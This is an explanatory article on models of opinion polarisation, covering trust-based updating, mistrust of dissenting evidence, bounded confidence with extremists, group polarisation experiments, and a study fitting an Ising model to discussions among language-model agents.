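Suppose Ann, Carol, Ben and Dave live in a row, in that order, and talk only to their next-door neighbours. Ann and Carol think the bridge has a 70% chance of opening on schedule, and Ben and Dave think it has a 30% chance. They tell each other only "yes" or "no", each thinks the others are right 60% of the time, and everyone counts every statement as new evidence.

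If Carol and Ben talked only to each other and took turns, they would end up on the same side. In the row, however, Carol hears a "yes" from Ann for every "no" from Ben. These cancel out, so she stays at 70%, and Ben likewise stays at 30%. Ann's only neighbour is Carol, so she hears only "yes" and reaches 95% after five rounds, while Dave reaches 5%. The four stay divided although they all trust each other.

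The example follows the original CODA model, in which trust is fixed. Martins reports that this model splits a population whose members talk only to neighbours into camps, and that moderates remain on the border between them, as Carol and Ben do here. If everybody can meet everybody, the initially larger side wins over the rest. Loops of mutual friends had a similar effect in simulations by Bouttier and colleagues.

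### Learned trust in a population

Martins then let trust change in populations of up to 1,000 agents, in which any two could meet. At each step, one random agent heard another's "yes" or "no" and updated both its opinion and its trust in that speaker. A trustworthy agent was right 55% of the time and a useless one 45%. Everybody started with the same trust in everybody else.

The populations either agreed or split into two camps that distrusted each other. As initial trust rose, the outcome changed sharply from division to agreement, which Martins compares to a first-order phase transition, like water freezing. Agents whose opinions started between 40% and 60% could agree with less trust than agents who started between 1% and 99%. Those who started within a percentage point of certainty needed the most trust.

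High confidence and low trust therefore lead to division in a crowd as well as in a pair, but the levels of confidence and trust at which it happens are different. Suppose Ann is 99% sure and trusts everybody at 70%. If she talks only to Ben and he keeps saying "no", her trust in him falls below 50% after five messages, while she is still 98.8% sure. She never changes sides. If she instead hears each "no" from a new person, whom she trusts at 70%, she changes sides after 58 messages.

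Trust also changes slowly in a crowd because each meeting affects Ann's trust in only one person. If her initial trust is 50%, a stranger's first statement changes her opinion of the stranger but not of the claim. This probably explains why, in a run with 1,000 agents and an initial trust of 50%, opinions still covered the whole range after each agent had heard roughly 200 statements. By 1,000 statements, the moderates were disappearing.

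Martins suggests a way to test the model. If a population is going to agree, it should do so fairly quickly, because a long period of doubt gives distrust time to build up.

### Discounting evidence from people who disagree

People who share evidence instead of opinions can still become divided. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) gives the example of Lyme disease, where doctors disagree about whether the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but they distrust each other's work.

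In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, everybody knows that treatment A works half the time, and each agent has an opinion on whether treatment B is better. Agents who think B is better try it several times per round and share their results with everybody. The rest use A and learn nothing new from it. B is in fact better, and if all the agents fully trust each other's results, they always end up agreeing, usually on the truth.

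O'Connor and Weatherall then made the agents doubt evidence from people who disagree with them. The listener mixes the opinions she would hold if the reported result were real and if it were not, and the weight on the first is:

chance that the result is real = 1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − the chance she gave it beforehand)

The gap between the two agents' opinions is d, and m is a mistrust multiplier. Once m × d reaches 1, one agent's report no longer affects the other. With m = 2, an agent ignores anyone whose opinion differs from hers by at least 50 percentage points.

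This can divide a pair even if both move towards the truth. Suppose Ann is 60% confident that B is better, Ben is 20% confident, m is 2, and B works 60% of the time if it is better and 40% if it is worse. Ann tries B ten times, succeeds seven times and moves to 88%. Ben only partly trusts her results and moves to 27%. The gap has grown from 40 points to 61, so he now ignores her results, and he doesn't try B himself because he thinks it is worse. She can become almost certain while he stays at 27%. If he had started at 30%, he would have moved to 45%, close enough to Ann to keep taking her results into account. A second result as good as the first would then have taken him just past 50%, and he would have started testing B himself.

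The researchers simulated groups of 2 to 20 agents, with 1,000 runs for each combination of settings. Across all settings, 50% of runs ended in stable division, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the falsehood. These shares depend on the settings they chose. Larger groups divided slightly more often, partly because a single holdout counted as division.

Stable camps appeared only when m was above 1. At m = 1, the agents always agreed eventually, though they took two or three times as long as agents without mistrust. At m = 1.1, an agent at 4% already ignores one at 99%. As in the averaging models, disagreement can last forever only if agents' influence on each other falls to zero.

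Another version removed the limit on m × d, so that agents treated a report from somebody far away as evidence for the opposite. Groups divided only slightly more often than when agents ignored such reports, but the division was more extreme, with the sceptics falling below 1% instead of stopping at various low probabilities. Reverse updating is therefore unnecessary for division in this model, but it pushes the sceptics to the extreme.

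O'Connor and Weatherall consider the agents' habit reasonable, though they do not call it fully rational, because some sources do mislead. They cite a committee, set up by tobacco companies in 1954 to study the health effects of smoking, that selectively shared misleading results. In their model, however, every agent reports honestly, and higher mistrust leaves more agents believing the falsehood.

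*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* extends the model to several unrelated claims and makes agents' trust in each other depend on how much they agree about all of them. Agents who agree on one claim then tend to agree on the others. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that this could help explain why Americans who doubt climate science also tend to see little risk in widespread gun ownership. This pattern can only appear in a group, because two people who disagree about two claims always look like two factions.

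### Limited tolerance and a few extremists

Under bounded confidence, a third person can help two others to agree. Suppose Ann is at 0.4 and Ben at −0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, and everybody ignores opinions more than 0.7 away. Ann and Ben would never move if they only had each other. If Carol starts at 0 and meets Ann halfway, both move to 0.2. Carol can then meet Ben halfway at −0.1, which leaves all three within 0.7 of each other.

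In a large population, people gather into clusters too far apart to influence each other. *How can extremism prevail?* (Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues, 2002) reports that the number of clusters is roughly the width of the scale divided by twice the tolerance, rounded down. A tolerance of 0.4 on this scale gives two clusters.

They then added a few extremists, using a model in which each agent has an opinion and an uncertainty that extends the same distance on either side of it. Ben's influence on Ann depends on how much of his range lies inside hers:

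influence = (overlap ÷ Ben's uncertainty) − 1, or 0 if this is negative

Suppose Ben is an extremist at 1 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and Ann is at 0 with an uncertainty of 1.4. His range, from 0.9 to 1.1, lies inside hers, so his influence on her is 1, the maximum. If an agent with this influence moves the other halfway towards its own opinion and uncertainty, Ann moves to 0.5 and her uncertainty falls to 0.75. She has no influence on him, because the overlap between their ranges, 0.2, is smaller than her uncertainty. After a few more meetings she is almost as extreme and as certain as he is.

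Extremists in a crowd compete with each other and with the moderates. These three runs each had 200 agents, with equal numbers of extremists at both ends:

| Moderates' uncertainty | Share of extremists | What the moderates did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 96% were not drawn to either extreme |
| 1.2 | 25% | 43% went to one extreme and 56% to the other |
| 1.4 | 10% | 98% went to the same extreme |

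In the third run, the moderates first gathered near the centre and became less uncertain as they agreed. Their cluster happened to lie slightly closer to one end, so the extremists at the other end stopped influencing it, and those at the nearer end gradually pulled it outwards. In another run with the same settings, the cluster was closer to the centre, so neither group of extremists continued to influence it and it stayed there.

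Other researchers failed to reproduce the frequency of each outcome. Deffuant, Weisbuch and colleagues (2013), in *The Results of Meadows and Cliff Are Wrong*, replied that the critics had measured the outcomes before the simulations had settled, though they conceded that the 2002 paper had not fully specified the measure. The outcomes also depend on the model. Deffuant and colleagues found that when each agent has a fixed tolerance, the moderates split between the extremes only in a narrow range of settings.

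### Repulsion on an endless line

Repulsion makes agreement harder in a large population than in a pair. Lanchier and Mercer (2023), in *Deffuant opinion dynamics with attraction and repulsion*, study infinitely many people on a line, each of whom talks to two neighbours. Opinions start at random between −1 and 1 but can move beyond that range. Without repulsion, neighbours come to agree if their tolerance is above 1, but disagreements persist if it is below 1. They prove that any repulsion, however weak, rules out agreement at every tolerance below 2, the full width of the starting range. Instead, at least one pair of neighbours moves apart without limit.

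If the tolerance is 1.9, two people with random opinions have only a 0.25% chance of starting too far apart. But an endless line contains infinitely many such pairs, and the proof shows that their neighbours cannot reliably pull them together.

Suppose Ann and Ben are already very far apart, and repulsion moves each of them by a tenth of the gap. Each time they meet, the gap grows by a factor of 1.2. When one of them meets a neighbour on the other side, the gap may shrink, but a large gap then opens up next to it, and the largest of the three neighbouring gaps is always at least 1.2/1.3, or 92%, of the old one. Such meetings are twice as common as meetings between Ann and Ben, so a typical set of three meetings multiplies the largest gap by at least 0.92 × 0.92 × 1.2, or about 1.02. If repulsion moves each of them by a fraction r of the gap, this minimum factor is (1 + 2r)³/(1 + 3r)², which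 is above 1 for every positive r.

This result depends on the line being infinite. In a finite group, everyone might happen to start close enough to agree, and the proof by Cornacchia and colleagues for a similar rule allows complete agreement. So weak repulsion makes consensus in a real town less certain, but still possible.

### Like-minded groups and divided ones

In 1961 James Stoner found that people chose riskier options after discussing them in a group than they had chosen alone. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni extended the finding from risk to attitudes in 1969. According to EBSCO's summary of their work, groups are likely to polarise when participants feel personally involved in the subject, as they probably did not in earlier conformity experiments about the lengths of lines.

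Macmillan's textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* notes that a group can end up more extreme than any of its members were at the start. Citing Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review, it gives two explanations that have lasted: people hear new arguments for the side they already favour, and they compare themselves with others who share their leaning. Brauer found that part of the effect also comes from people repeating their own opinion.

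Group polarisation can be justified. Five people who are each 70% sure of a claim for unrelated reasons should be 98.6% sure after pooling them. A shift towards the extreme is therefore evidence of double counting only if the members had little new to tell each other.

The same reasoning predicts that an evenly divided group will become more moderate. Three people at 70% and three at 30%, all with unrelated reasons, should move to 50%. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments, with 455 students in total, on groups made up of two opposed camps of similar size. The camps should move apart if people mainly compare themselves with others, but closer together if they mainly respond to arguments. They moved much closer together. The groups as a whole also shifted towards an extreme, but this effect was relatively small. The camps converged less on popular topics, perhaps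 because the students had already heard most of the arguments.

What to do about extreme opinions depends on their cause. If people become extreme because they talk only to others who agree with them, meeting the other side should moderate them, but if they become extreme because they treat their opponents' statements as evidence for the opposite, meeting the other side should make them more extreme. These experiments support the first prediction, as does the experiment in Groningen, where students moved towards the partners they disagreed with. The main evidence for the second is the small shift among Republicans in Bail and colleagues' Twitter experiment.

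Someone with intermediate views might help in either case. For Lyme disease, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking a neutral group of researchers to review the evidence, because doctors who ignore their opponents might listen to people whose views are closer to their own.

### Arbitrary labels

Two people who distrust each other can settle at opposite extremes, but three people who all distrust each other cannot, because at least two of them must be on the same side. If Ann says "yes" and Ben says "no", Carol has equal reason to move away from both, a conflict physicists call frustration.

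*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* simulates what happens when such relationships form in populations of 100 agents that use the paper's neural-network learning rule. Each agent has a label, A or B, unrelated to the issues they discuss. Some agents are biased, so they perceive a message as closer to their own opinion than it is if the sender shares their label, and as further away if the sender has the other label.

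Suppose Ann is 80% sure of a claim and somebody denies it. Without bias, she gives the denial a 20% chance of being right. With a bias of 0.5, this becomes 37% if the speaker shares her label and 9% if not. With a bias of 1, it becomes 56% for a speaker who shares her label, so she trusts that person more after they disagree with her.

The outcome depends on how strong the bias is and how many agents have it:

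| Bias | Trust | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Agents trust those who agree with them | Two camps, unrelated to the labels |
| Moderate and common | Agents trust their own label | The two labels hold opposed opinions |
| Strong, with many unbiased agents | Trust still follows the labels | Two camps, unrelated to the labels |
| In favour of the other label, and common | Agents distrust their own label and trust the other | No clear camps |

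The last case is frustrated because any three agents either all share a label and distrust each other, or include two who distrust each other but both trust the third.

The first row is the most relevant to the distrust account because the population divides without any bias, and chance differences at the start decide who joins which camp. The result comes from simulated learners, with two runs per setting. The researchers tested a language model only on single updates, so they have not shown that a population of language models would behave this way.

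### A physical model of language-model groups

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied groups of language models and fixed who was friendly with whom. They ran about 10,000 groups, usually of 32 agents, on four small models. For eight rounds, the agents discussed either a mathematics problem with two possible answers or a political statement. Each agent had its own persona and received its messages in two sets, one from friendly agents and one from unfriendly ones.

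El and colleagues fitted a version of the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up:

log-odds of saying "yes" = F × (friendly "yes"es − friendly "no"s) + U × (unfriendly "yes"es − unfriendly "no"s) + the agent's own leaning

F and U are the pull of one friendly and one unfriendly neighbour. A negative U means that agents move away from unfriendly neighbours. For the political statements, the fitted values were:

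| Model | F | U |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.00 | −0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.76 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.99 | 0.20 |

Only GPT-4o mini clearly moved away from unfriendly neighbours. When its only neighbour says "yes", a GPT-4o mini agent with no leaning of its own says "yes" 95% of the time if the neighbour is friendly and 38% of the time if the neighbour is unfriendly. This repulsion would hardly polarise a pair, but it grows stronger with more unfriendly neighbours who agree. With five of them all saying "yes", the agent would say "yes" only 9% of the time. On the mathematics problems, U was positive for all four models.

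Because friendly agents had much more influence than unfriendly ones, groups increasingly reached consensus over the eight rounds. Agents also became more consistent in their answers. El and colleagues explain this with the model's "temperature", which measures how random the agents' choices are. A group stays undecided above a critical temperature and settles into agreement or opposed camps below it. All their fitted groups were below the critical temperature.

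The formula predicted agents' next opinions with 75% to 86% accuracy, on a measure where predicting no change scores 50%. Accuracy was 61% to 77% when the formula predicted all eight rounds from the initial opinions. It did about as well on mixed groups of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half running DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The study does not show how common polarisation is, because the researchers set the boundaries between "indifference", "polarisation" and "consensus" so that equal numbers of cases fell into each. It cannot test Martins's account either, because the agents saw only the latest messages and their relationships never changed, so they had no chance to learn distrust. An unfriendly neighbour is also different from one who is usually wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna moved away from colleagues with bad track records, but El and colleagues' agents had no such records.
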